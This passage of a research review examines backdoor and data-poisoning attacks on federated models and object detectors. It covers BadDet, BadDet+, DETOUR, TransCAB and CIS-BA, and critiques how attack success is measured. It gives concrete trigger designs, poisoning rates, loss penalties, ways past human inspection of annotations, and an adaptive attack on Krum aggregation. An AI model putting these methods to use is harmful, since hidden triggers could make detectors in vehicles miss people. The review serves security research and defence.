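Fenaux and colleagues offer a theory of why single defences fail. They describe an attack by its deviation, δ:

δ = distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update

Filters and robust averages work when δ is large, because such updates stand out or hit a limit. When δ is small, fine-tuning the shared model on clean data can easily undo the change without damaging the rest of the model. An attacker who faces only one of these defences can choose a δ that it handles badly, but against both he needs a δ small enough to pass the first and large enough to survive the second. If a filter stops every attack with δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below 3, he can choose 4. If fine-tuning worked up to 6, he would have no safe choice. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no safe δ.

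They tested the idea against a much stronger attacker than the one in BackFed. This attacker knows the server's rule and sees all the honest updates before sending his own. Against Krum, for example, he sends a mixture:

submitted update = α × malicious update + (1 − α) × average honest update

The attacker simulates Krum and searches for the largest α between 0 and 1 at which Krum still selects his update. With one malicious client among 20, he reached a success rate of 97.3% on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, Krum limited the repeated patch attack to 5.1% on the same dataset. Krum's protection depended heavily on the attacker not adapting to it.

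For the clean-data defence, Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. They used a schedule with a high initial learning rate and limited the size of each step, since without the limit the training often destroyed the model. They counted a defence as broken when the success rate reached 50%. The table includes Multi-Metrics, which keeps the 30% of updates that look most typical, and median-of-means, which averages clients in random groups and takes the median of the groups:

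| Defence | Malicious clients needed, defence alone | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | Success rate with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

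Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client. Three of the combinations withstood eight malicious clients, the most that Fenaux and colleagues tried. The same three also withstood eight on MNIST and on an uneven split of CIFAR-10.

The researchers are generous in calling these three "undefeated", since a backdoor that works on 35.5% of triggered images would still be useful to many attackers. The loss of accuracy is also larger than the "minimal degradation" they claim, since an undefended model with eight attackers was 84.6% accurate, between 5 and 10 points higher. And the attacks were designed to beat each filter or robust average on its own, not the combination. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the pair, but this assumes that their attacks are optimal and that δ captures everything that matters.

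BackFed gives some reason to doubt the assumption about δ. According to the theory, every filter or robust average stops an attack that deviates far enough. But in BackFed's single-shot tests, scaled updates got past Krum on CIFAR-10, apparently because they resembled one another, and past FoolsGold on both datasets. The similarity of the malicious updates to one another seems to matter, as well as their distance from the honest ones. However, the theory assumes an honest majority, and Dao and colleagues don't make clear how many malicious clients took part in the attacked round.

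The two studies also disagree about whether the server may hold clean data. Dao and colleagues rule this out because they consider it contrary to the purpose of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a trusted client, a public dataset or volunteers could supply the data. The amount is small, less than an average client holds in their experiments, but without it their combined defences lose the half that removes small deviations.

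## BadDet: poisoning the annotations of an object detector

An attacker can poison a classifier's training image by changing its one label, but a detector's annotation may list many boxes, so the attacker must decide which boxes to change and where to put the trigger relative to them. The experiments described here trained each detector centrally on one pool of data, without the federated averaging that can dilute the poison.

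### Four ways to poison a street scene

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, defined four attacks on detectors. Suppose a training picture shows a person and two cars, so that its annotation reads "person, car, car", and the attacker has chosen the class "person". The attacks would change the picture as follows:

| Attack | Where the trigger goes | Annotation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A random place in the picture | person, car, car, and a new "person" box around the trigger |
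| Regional misclassification | Top left corner of each car's box | person, person, person |
| Global misclassification | Top left corner of the picture | person, person, person |
| Object disappearance | Top left corner of the person's box | car, car |

(Chan and colleagues call "person" the target class in all four attacks. In a disappearance attack it is really the source class, since it is the one the detector should miss.)

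The two misclassification attacks produce the same annotation and leave every box in place. The only difference is that the regional attack puts a trigger on each car, while the global attack uses one trigger for the whole picture. A poisoned picture in the regional attack never contains both a car with a trigger and a car without one, so the detector has no example from which to learn that a trigger should affect only the car it is on.

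### What the changes do to the loss

Misclassification attacks change only the class loss, one of the three parts of a detector's loss, so they are the closest equivalent of an attack on a classifier. A generation attack affects all three parts, because the detector must predict an object at the trigger, classify it as a person and give it a box of the right size.

Disappearance attacks work mainly through the presence loss. Once the attacker has deleted the person's box, the training software has nothing to match with the candidate boxes around her, so it treats them as background. In the YOLO family of detectors, each candidate box has a confidence C. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, describe a presence loss with two terms:

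presence loss = sum of (C − IoU)² over candidates matched to an object + λ × sum of C² over unmatched candidates

Suppose a candidate has a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 with the person's box. With the annotation intact, the candidate adds (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 to the loss. After the attacker deletes the box, the candidate adds λ × 0.81, and training pushes its confidence towards zero. Clean pictures of people still push the confidence up, so the detector can fit both the clean and the poisoned pictures only by lowering its confidence when the trigger is present.

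### BadDet's results

Chan and colleagues poisoned only the data and had no control over training. They attacked two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using two standard collections of annotated photographs, PASCAL VOC (20 classes) and COCO (80 classes). The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pattern. The last four columns give attack success rates:

| Attack | Pictures poisoned | Trigger size, in pixels | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
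|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

The 75.7% reported for the global attack is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the regional figure above it, and the text states that the global attack always did worse than the regional one on the same detector and data.

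Generation was the easiest attack, presumably because the detector only has to learn one new pattern, whatever else is in the picture. Misclassification did worse on COCO partly because COCO has many small objects that the detector misses anyway, and Chan and colleagues counted these misses as failures. They also counted a misclassification as successful when a box's label changed to "person", but later work on BadDet+ disputes this measure.

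Successes for the disappearance attack included any person for whom the detector's confidence fell from above 0.5 to below it. Clean detectors lost fewer than 5% of people when the researchers added the trigger, so it was not simply hiding them from view.

Moving the trigger to a random place inside the box, in both training and testing, made almost no difference to the attack's success. The success rate against Faster R-CNN on VOC was 88.3% for regional misclassification and 67.8% for disappearance. In DBA's tests on handwritten digits, by contrast, the trigger's position strongly affected how much of the backdoor survived further honest training.

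The success of the disappearance attack depended on the target class. When Chan and colleagues changed the target from "person" to "sheep", the attack's success rate fell to 37.2%, while the other attacks worked about as well as before. VOC has few sheep annotations to delete, so they could poison only 1% of the pictures.

These poisoning rates are high for a federation. If ten clients held equal shares of the data, three of them would have to poison every image they had to reach 30%.

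The nearest thing to a durability test was fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO pictures, then trained them further on clean VOC pictures:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, after fine-tuning | YOLOv3, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Disappearance | 63.0% | 50.9% |

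The abstract's claim that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor therefore holds for generation and disappearance but hardly for misclassification. Chan and colleagues suggest that the two datasets define some classes differently. For instance, "TV" in VOC includes computer monitors, and the trigger made the detector label only 5% of TVs as people, compared with 38% of cars. Honest clients in a federation would normally share one set of classes, so the misclassification backdoor might fade more slowly there.

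Chan and colleagues also proposed a defence, Detector Cleanse, which checks pictures while the trained detector is in use. It blends pieces of clean objects into each predicted box and measures how evenly the detector's probabilities are then spread over the classes. For a triggered box, they tend to stay unusually concentrated on the false class, while for a suppressed object they are unusually even. The defence needs no access to updates or training data, so it would also work on a federated detector.

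Detector Cleanse's error rates are probably higher than they look. In a test on 500 clean and 500 poisoned pictures, the paper reports 87.3% accuracy against the disappearance attack, with 7.7% of poisoned pictures missed and 5.0% of clean ones wrongly flagged. Those error rates would imply an accuracy of about 94%, not 87.3%. The three reported figures add up to 100%, so the errors are apparently shares of all 1,000 pictures. That would mean Detector Cleanse missed 77 of the 500 poisoned pictures, or 15.4%.

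### Boxes of zero size

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, made a detector miss objects of any class. They put a white patch in the centre of randomly chosen objects and set the width and height of those objects' boxes to zero. A box with no area has an IoU of zero with every candidate, so this should have much the same effect as deleting the box. In the street scene, the attacker could zero one car's box and leave the person and the other car correctly annotated. The attack is "untargeted" because it does not target a particular class, but it is still a backdoor because the detector works normally without the patch.

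The patch covered 1% of each object's box, and the researchers poisoned 5% of COCO. They measured AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on pictures with the patch:

| Detector | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 53.1% | 14.1% |
| TOOD | 55.4% | 22.0% |

On images without the patch, poisoning lowered each detector's mAP by at most one point. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on real objects, including scissors and a phone, and the detector missed those objects, but the paper shows only a few examples.

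They describe their attack as the first backdoor against object detection, and a footnote acknowledges BadDet as concurrent work, but both had predecessors. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) had already made a detector miss people who wore a particular blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. *Dangerous Cloak* cites two earlier attacks on detectors, one of which made a detector classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

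To poison the data, Ma and colleagues filmed volunteers in the T-shirt and left the wearer's bounding box out of the annotations. They also filmed people in black and yellow versions of the same shirt and annotated them normally, which taught the detector that the bear alone was not the trigger. In their own videos, the attack's success rate against one-stage detectors, such as YOLO, averaged more than 98% in nearly all settings.

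### Backdoors with correct annotations

Anyone who compares a picture with its annotation may notice a missing box. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by changing only the pictures. For a disappearance attack, they scattered five small patches of coloured noise over the background, outside every box. In the street scene, these would go on the road, the walls and the sky. The detector learns to treat the patch as background, and tends to treat a person as background too when the patch later appears on them.

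BadDet's generation attack put the patch on every object of one class, "hair dryer", which occurs in only 0.16% of COCO's training pictures. The detector learned to associate the patch with that class and later detected a hair dryer wherever the patch appeared.

| Detector | Pictures poisoned for disappearance | Disappearance | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
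| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

These success rates are not comparable with Chan and colleagues' because Cheng and colleagues tested disappearance only on objects that the detector had found without the patch and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. Cheng and colleagues did show that a much lower poisoning rate can be enough. On YOLOv3, disappearance succeeded 92.6% of the time with 5% of the pictures poisoned, but only 43.9% with 1%.

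Clean mAP stayed within a point of normal, but this is weak evidence that the generation attack did not harm detection of ordinary hair dryers. Every hair dryer in the training set carried the patch, so the detector never trained on one without it. Hair dryers are one of 80 classes, so if their AP fell from 20% to zero, mAP would fall by only 0.25 points.

*TransCAB* (2022) describes another way past human inspection, which exploits the fact that training software shrinks large photographs. The attack has three steps:

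1. The attacker photographs a scene with a person in the trigger T-shirt.
2. He makes a larger copy and erases the wearer with an editing tool.
3. He alters the copy just enough that, when the software shrinks it, the wearer reappears.

An inspector sees an empty stretch of street with a correct annotation, but the detector trains on an image of a person with no bounding box. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) had already used the same method against lane-detection software.

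The *TransCAB* attack made YOLOv4 miss wearers about 90% of the time with 20 of 14,041 pictures poisoned (0.14%). The researchers had to choose the pictures carefully, since two random sets of 20 gave success rates of 59% and 94%. The better set had more pictures with the bear facing the camera and covered the scenes more evenly. The attacker must also know what size the software will shrink the pictures to.

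The annotation is correct only for the large picture, so the detector still trains on an incorrect annotation, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' attack the annotation is correct for the picture the detector receives.

A malicious client in a federation has little need for either disguise, because the server never sees its pictures. Correct annotations matter more to an outsider who can influence what an honest client photographs but not how it labels the photographs. Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack might suit such an outsider, who could stick patches on walls and kerbs where cameras will record them, though the patches would have to appear in several per cent of the pictures.

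### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

YOLO predicts boxes and classes together in one stage. Faster R-CNN has two stages. A region proposal network first picks out areas likely to contain an object, and a second network classifies them and adjusts their boxes. A disappearance attack can work at either stage. Misclassification depends on the second stage, because the proposal network only separates objects from background.

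*TransCAB* offers an explanation of how this affects poisoning. One-stage detectors train on far more background candidates than object candidates. A wearer without a box appears among the background candidates, and one with a wrong label appears only among the rarer object candidates. Faster R-CNN samples the two kinds more evenly, so it should learn wrong labels from fewer pictures. Misclassification did succeed about 93% of the time on Faster R-CNN with 20 poisoned pictures, but less than 80% of the time on CenterNet, a one-stage detector, even with 0.5% of the pictures poisoned.

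By the same reasoning, Faster R-CNN should be harder to attack with disappearance, but the evidence conflicts. Ma and colleagues report that they could not plant their T-shirt backdoor in it by data poisoning alone and also had to alter the training. Cheng and colleagues poisoned every picture and still had less success on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3. Yet Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack, which used only poisoned data, worked better on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3 with both datasets. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that two-stage detectors resist data poisoning is therefore too broad. The type of trigger or the number of poisoned pictures may matter as much as the number of stages.

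DETR is a transformer, a network that relates all parts of the picture to one another. It makes a fixed number of predictions, pairs each annotated object with one of them, and trains the rest to report "no object". Cheng and colleagues do not explain why the disappearance attack worked only half the time on DETR. It may be because DETR's unpaired predictions are not tied to particular places as YOLO's candidates are, so the model learns less about a spot on an empty road from a patch placed there.

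### Backdoors in learned prompts

Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors look for whatever classes a user names in a text prompt. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attacked two of them, Grounding DINO and GLIP. Users can adapt these detectors by prompt tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers that go into the network along with the picture and the text. In Raj and Arora's scenario, the person a user hires to do the tuning plants the backdoor.

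Unlike BadDet, the TrAP attack requires control of the training procedure. It tunes the trigger together with the prompts, starting with a large trigger and later shrinking it to 10% of the object's width and height. It changes the annotations much as BadDet does, assigning a false class to cause misclassification and removing the box to make the detector miss the object.

On Grounding DINO, the misclassification attack succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on six small datasets, and clean mAP was higher after tuning on all of them. Tuning only the text prompts never raised the success rate above 33%. In a smaller test of object generation on a vehicle dataset, TrAP succeeded 94.4% of the time.

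Some of the high success rates mean little. On a dataset of two kinds of mushroom, with 41 training pictures and five test pictures, misclassification succeeded 100% of the time. But mAP measured against the true labels fell only from 90.2% to 82.3% when the trigger was present. With only two classes, neither can have had an AP below 64.6%, so the detector must often have kept the correct label alongside the false one.

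Even the text-only version of the disappearance attack had a success rate of 100% on the vehicle dataset, yet the AP for buses was 78.57% both with and without the trigger. Raj and Arora explain that a detector can reach a high success rate by suppressing the class everywhere. AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their size, so if the detector gave every bus a confidence below 0.5, they would all count as vanished while AP stayed the same.

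They therefore called a disappearance attack successful only if prompt tuning had raised the class's clean AP and the trigger at least halved the class's AP. By this standard, TrAP succeeded on five of the six datasets with Grounding DINO and four with GLIP. The worst case was GLIP on a set of aerial photographs with 52 training pictures. Its clean AP for cars fell from 24.8% before tuning to 4.5% afterwards, a drop that any ordinary test would reveal.

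The backdoor could also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. When Grounding DINO was prompted with "a bus" instead of "bus", the success rate of misclassification fell from 79% to 4%, while clean mAP fell by only two points. Raj and Arora suspect that the attack had overfitted to the single word, and that an attacker could avoid this by training on several wordings.

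## BadDet+ and DETOUR: measuring success and moving the trigger

Published success rates for attacks on detectors depend heavily on what researchers count as a success. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier teams counted successes too generously and rarely tested triggers that move or change size. They retested several attacks, including the original BadDet, and built a stronger one, also called BadDet+. All the detectors discussed here were trained centrally.

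### Two boxes on one object

NMS usually keeps overlapping boxes of different classes, so a detector can report both the target class and the true class for one object. The usual ASR for misclassification counts every triggered object on which the detector reports the target class, even if it also reports the true class.

Suppose the target class is "car" and a test contains 100 triggered people. The detector puts a "car" box on 90 of them, but 60 of those 90 also keep a "person" box. The usual ASR is 90%, but it falls to 30% under a strict definition that also requires the "person" box to disappear. This matters in a vehicle because software that brakes for any detected person would still brake for those 60.

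Dunnett and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects for which the detector still reports the true class. For both rates, a box counts only if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5. They test each object separately, in a copy of the picture where only that object has a trigger.

In the example, if the ten people without a "car" box all keep their "person" boxes, the TDR is 70%. The two rates do not give the strict success rate exactly, but they limit it:

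ASR − TDR ≤ strict success rate ≤ 100% − TDR

Here the limits are 20% and 30%. (The strict rate also can't exceed the ASR.) Applying them to Dunnett and colleagues' results on COCO, where the trigger was a blue square added digitally to the centre of an object's box, gives the last column:

| Detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | Strict success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 99.5% | 75.9% | About 24% |
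| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 99.5% | 44.7% | About 55% |
| DINO | BadDet | 99.3% | 58.3% | 41–42% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 99.3% | 2.8% | About 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 99.5% | 3.2% | 96–97% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 97.3% | 1.5% | 96–97% |

FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer related to DETR. BadDet looks slightly better than BadDet+ on all three detectors by the usual measure, but it succeeds about a quarter to a half as often as BadDet+ by the strict one.

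Both rates also depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold keeps more leftover true-class boxes, so two attacks can be compared fairly only at the same threshold.

### A low mAP with the objects still detected

Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by the fall in AP on triggered pictures, but AP also falls when a detector adds wrong boxes. Suppose a picture has one car, and the detector returns one correct "car" box and two misplaced ones with higher confidence. It has found the car, but only at a precision of 1/3, so AP is 33%.

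Dunnett and colleagues found this problem when they retested the attack on COCO:

| Detector | mAP on triggered pictures | Triggered objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75% | 44.35% |
| FCOS | 4.89% | 28.65% |
| DINO | 0.19% | 97.88% |

FCOS still found more than 70% of the objects when its mAP was below 5%, so low mAP was a poor measure of how many objects had disappeared. The detector often drew duplicate boxes, or "phantom" boxes beside the object. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that these came from training on boxes of zero size. When they deleted the boxes instead, the disappearance rate was still only 35.13% on FCOS and 39.65% on Faster R-CNN, so phantom boxes were not the attack's only weakness.

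AP can also fail to reflect a disappearance, as in Raj and Arora's test on buses. Counting the objects that disappear is more direct, but it requires a comparison with clean pictures, because a detector may miss some objects even without the trigger.

### Penalising the true class

BadDet+ changes the annotations much as BadDet does. It then adds a penalty to the detector's loss whenever a predicted box overlaps a triggered object and still has a high score for the object's true class. For detectors that score each class independently, the penalty for one such box is:

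penalty = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)], where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here z is the box's score for the true class, and τ is the level above which the attacker wants to suppress it. If z is 3 above τ, the penalty is about 3.05. If z is 3 below τ, the penalty is only about 0.05. Training therefore pushes the true-class score down until it is well below τ, then mostly leaves it alone. The ordinary loss does the rest by teaching the detector to report the target class or nothing. The attacker minimises:

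detector's usual loss + λ × sum of the penalties

Dunnett and colleagues poisoned half the images and set λ to 1, except on YOLOv5, where they used 0.001. The attack made 97% to 98% of triggered objects disappear on COCO. It lowered clean accuracy by about one point of mAP on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, but by six points on DINO (from 50.4% to 44.4%), a drop that a user might well notice.

The penalty requires control of the training procedure, so in a federation BadDet+ would count as model poisoning, whereas a client that only had bad annotations could carry out BadDet. Dunnett and colleagues argue that the extra control is necessary because poisoning a larger share of the pictures did not make the older attacks reliable. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, BadDet still left many objects with both labels when every eligible picture was poisoned.

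BadDet did better on DINO and YOLOv5 when more than half the pictures were poisoned. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that this is because those detectors match each object to one prediction during training, so the false label acts on the prediction that matters. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to one object, and some of them may keep the true class. YOLOv5's loss also penalizes even a modest score for the true class. The penalty that BadDet+ adds was therefore largely redundant on YOLOv5, and BadDet+ did slightly worse than BadDet at misclassification there.

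The researchers' conclusion that data poisoning alone is "consistently unreliable" for disappearance is too strong. In their own tests, simply deleting boxes made 97.43% of triggered objects disappear on DINO. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) also reports hiding people with a T-shirt trigger when the victim outsources only the data, though a T-shirt is much larger than a small square and the attack had to hide only one class.

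The BadDet+ backdoor was difficult to remove. After the detector was fine-tuned on 50 or 100 clean pictures of traffic signs, the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases, though a defender with more clean pictures might do better. Compressing test pictures as JPEGs did not help much unless the compression was strong enough to damage normal detection.

### Counting pictures or objects

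Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, describe an attack on DETR with six possible goals. An appendix defines success for a whole triggered picture:

| Goal | The picture counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| Misclassification as a chosen class | At least one box of that class fits a real object |
| Misclassification as any wrong class | At least one box with a wrong class fits a real object |
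| Disappearance of a chosen class | No box fits any object of that class |
| Disappearance of everything | No box fits any real object |
| Generation of a chosen class | At least one box of that class fits no real object |
| Generation of any class | At least one box fits no real object |

A box "fits" an object if their IoU reaches a set threshold. When measuring misclassification as a chosen class, Liu, Qiao and colleagues exclude objects that already belong to that class.

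Suppose there are 100 pictures with five cars each, and the trigger makes the detector label one car in every picture as a person. The ASR for misclassification is 100% by picture but 20% by object. For disappearance, the ASR is lower by picture than by object. If the detector misses four of the five cars in every picture, the ASR is 80% by object but 0% by picture, because the detector still finds one car in each.

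It is unclear which count produced DETOUR's published results, because another appendix in the paper describes ASR as the percentage of objects that the model predicts as the attacker wants. The two counts could differ greatly for street scenes and other crowded pictures.

The misclassification rule also ignores any remaining boxes with the true class label, although Liu, Qiao and colleagues cite BadDet+. In the example, all 100 pictures would still count as successes if every mislabelled car also kept its "car" box.

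The two papers also treat relabelled objects differently. If a detector labels a triggered person as a dog, BadDet+ counts the person as having disappeared because the true class is gone, while DETOUR does not because a box still fits the person. DETOUR's rule is closer to the ordinary meaning of "disappear".

Taken literally, DETOUR's rule for measuring attacks that make one class disappear counts a picture as a success even if it never contained an object of that class. Liu, Qiao and colleagues probably excluded such pictures, since one attack in their comparison scored only 9.72% by this measure when they moved the trigger around the picture.

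The generation rules count any stray box as a success, including false alarms that a clean detector would also produce. A trigger trained in one corner succeeded 58.25% of the time, averaged over the whole picture, when any false box counted, and 27.40% of the time when the false box had to be of one chosen class. Some of these boxes may have had nothing to do with the trigger. Running the same triggered pictures through a clean detector would show how many.

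### Moving and resizing the trigger

Liu, Qiao and colleagues trained DETR with a trigger fixed in the top left corner, then moved the trigger at test time. They placed it at each point on a 12 × 12 grid and averaged the success rates. For triggers between 10 and 40 pixels wide, the average was only about 4%.

They found that a trigger also works near the place where the detector learned it, which they call the "trigger radiating effect". A 50-pixel trigger succeeded about 83% of the time in a small area near the corner, but only 5.9% of the time on average over the whole picture. The trigger therefore doesn't have to match its training position exactly, but it does have to stay close to it, which is a narrower result than the "location-agnostic" activation the researchers describe. Training with the trigger in two places raised the average over the whole picture to between 17.4% and 47.4%.

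The attack's success also depended on the trigger's size. A trigger trained at 50 pixels had a success rate of 87% at that size, about 70% when enlarged to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when reduced to 10.

DETOUR deals with both problems by varying the trigger during training. The trigger is a mug that the researchers photographed from several angles. In each pass through the training data, the attacker picks one view of the mug, then gives it a random size and position in each poisoned picture. Liu, Qiao and colleagues poisoned 30% of the pictures for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

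The table compares DETOUR with a patch that stayed in the top left corner during training. Both triggers were 50 × 50 pixels at test time, in pictures of 640 × 640:

| Goal | Fixed patch, in the corner | Fixed patch, all positions | DETOUR, in the corner | DETOUR, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification as a chosen class | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Disappearance of a chosen class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
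| Generation of a chosen class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

The two attacks would look equally good from the corner columns alone. The difference at other positions came from varying the trigger's position, which is simple enough for an attacker who controls only the training pictures. At 70 × 70 pixels, DETOUR averaged 87.35% over all positions and all six goals, compared with 91.35% at 50 × 50.

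It seems doubtful that these results come from COCO, the dataset the paper names. COCO has about 118,000 training pictures, and ten passes through the training data took about 764 seconds on a computer with one graphics card, which would mean processing more than 1,500 pictures a second. The much smaller VOC dataset, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues used in their preliminary tests, fits that time better. If the results come from VOC, these rates reflect an easier task than most COCO results do.

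BadDet's attack that misclassifies individual objects is less affected by this problem, because the trigger sits on the object and objects appear all over the training pictures. The remaining variation is in the trigger's size and its position on the object.

Chan and colleagues tested random trigger positions inside the box and found that the success rate hardly changed. Dunnett and colleagues overlook this test when they say that all earlier attacks had tested only one fixed position. However, Chan and colleagues used the usual ASR, which can hide part of the effect. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), random positions lowered BadDet's ASR on FCOS from 93.3% to 84.9% and nearly doubled its TDR, from 34.5% to 67.0%. The strict success rate therefore fell from somewhere between 59% and 66% to somewhere between 18% and 33%.

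BadDet+ was less sensitive to position. On MTSD, random trigger positions lowered its disappearance rate from 93.8% to 83.7% on FCOS and by about 5 or 6 points on the other three detectors. The rate for Luo and colleagues' attack fell from 61.9% to 32.8% on FCOS. The positions varied in both training and testing, so none of these attacks was tested at a position entirely left out of training.

To measure the effect of patch size, Dunnett and colleagues retested the attack by Cheng and colleagues, which scatters patches over the background during training. With patches of one fixed size in both training and testing, the attack made 61.8% of objects disappear on Faster R-CNN. Scaling the test patches to the objects lowered the rate to 38.2%. Training with patches of random sizes restored it to 61.9%.

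Dunnett and colleagues also varied the trigger's colour on FCOS and DINO. BadDet+ did better with green, red, yellow or multicoloured squares than with the original blue one. The researchers call the effect of colour minimal, but the gap in success rate between blue and the best other colour was always slightly larger than the gap between fixed and random positions. The largest colour gap was for disappearance on FCOS, where blue reached 83.7% and green and yellow both reached 96.3%. Red and yellow are more likely to blend into traffic signs, so contrast with the object does not seem to be essential.

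### From pasted triggers to photographs

MTSD consists of real photographs, but Dunnett and colleagues added the triggers digitally. To test physical triggers, they used the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset (PTSD), which the developers of an earlier attack, Morph, had introduced. The detectors trained on digital triggers in MTSD, then had to respond to physical ones in PTSD. Calculating the limits on strict success as before gives the last column:

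| Detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | Strict success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 79.8% | 81.2% | At most 19% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.1% | 99.0% | At most 1% |
| DINO | BadDet | 79.8% | 22.2% | 58–78% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 82.1% | 21.8% | 60–78% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 85.2% | 44.4% | 41–56% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 89.8% | 26.8% | 63–73% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 81.5% | 18.5% | 63–81% |
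| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 67.7% | 30.9% | 37–68% |

These figures are averages for triggers placed high on the sign, low on it, or in both places, with the same positions used in training. The second row shows the problem with the usual ASR most clearly. By that measure, BadDet succeeded on 94% of signs on Faster R-CNN, but the detector still recognised 99% of them correctly.

BadDet+ was also less effective with physical triggers. On FCOS, its disappearance rate was 93.8% with digital triggers and 59.6% with physical ones. The rate fell least on DINO, from 97.8% to 85.2%. Training with random trigger positions did little harm and slightly raised the disappearance rate on physical signs for three of the four detectors. An attacker who cannot control exactly where a sticker will go therefore has good reason to vary its position in training.

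DETOUR's evidence is less direct. Liu, Qiao and colleagues pasted photographs of a real mug into the test pictures. A pasted mug has the wrong lighting and shadows for the scene, and nothing partly hides it. The researchers also picked a random view of the mug for each test position, but don't describe holding back any views from training. The results show that the backdoor can respond to several pictures of one mug, but not that it would respond to the mug on a table from an unfamiliar angle.

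### A trigger made of two objects

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, avoid adding a pattern altogether. Their trigger is a spatial relation between two ordinary objects, a person and an umbrella held overhead. They define the relation by the objects' boxes:

- The top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box.
- The left and right sides of the person's box lie between those of the umbrella's box.

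Suppose the umbrella's box runs from 100 to 300 pixels across the picture, and the person's from 150 to 250. If the person's head is also at the right height, the trigger is present. If the umbrella moves 60 pixels to the right, its box runs from 160 to 360, and the trigger is gone because the left edge of the person's box is now outside the umbrella's.

The attacker only needs to change annotations. Zhao and colleagues searched COCO for pairs that met the conditions and found 3,645 of them in 1,779 pictures, which make up 1.5% of the training set. They either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. In some tests they also attacked the umbrella, relabelling it as a boat or deleting its box. The attack worked reliably once more than 0.9% of the pictures contained altered annotations.

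The network has to process both objects together to use such a trigger. In YOLOv3, the backdoor appeared in the output that divides the picture into a 40 × 40 grid, but not in the output with the finer 80 × 80 grid. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each cell of the finer grid responds to an area too small to cover both the person and the umbrella.

They tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine real videos filmed with a phone, a total of 17,100 frames by their count. The frames in their tables add up to 17,000. Six videos varied the light, distance and viewing angle while a person kept the umbrella overhead. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of the trigger position, with two different people and two different umbrellas. Average results for attacks on the person were:

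| Measure | YOLOv3, misclassification | YOLOv3, disappearance | YOLOv8, misclassification | YOLOv8, disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, steady trigger | 99.67% | 99.66% | 99.18% | 98.80% |
| ASR, moving umbrella | 97.96% | 95.38% | 96.56% | 95.94% |
| False triggers, moving umbrella | 1.13% | 0.47% | 3.92% | 1.62% |

The false trigger rate is the share of frames outside the trigger condition in which the attack happened anyway. Its highest value was 10.99%, for misclassification by YOLOv8 in one video. Zhao and colleagues traced most of the false triggers in that video to frames in which the boxes were close to the limits of the trigger condition. Such borderline cases are possible because a person can be almost under an umbrella, whereas a sticker is usually either present or absent.

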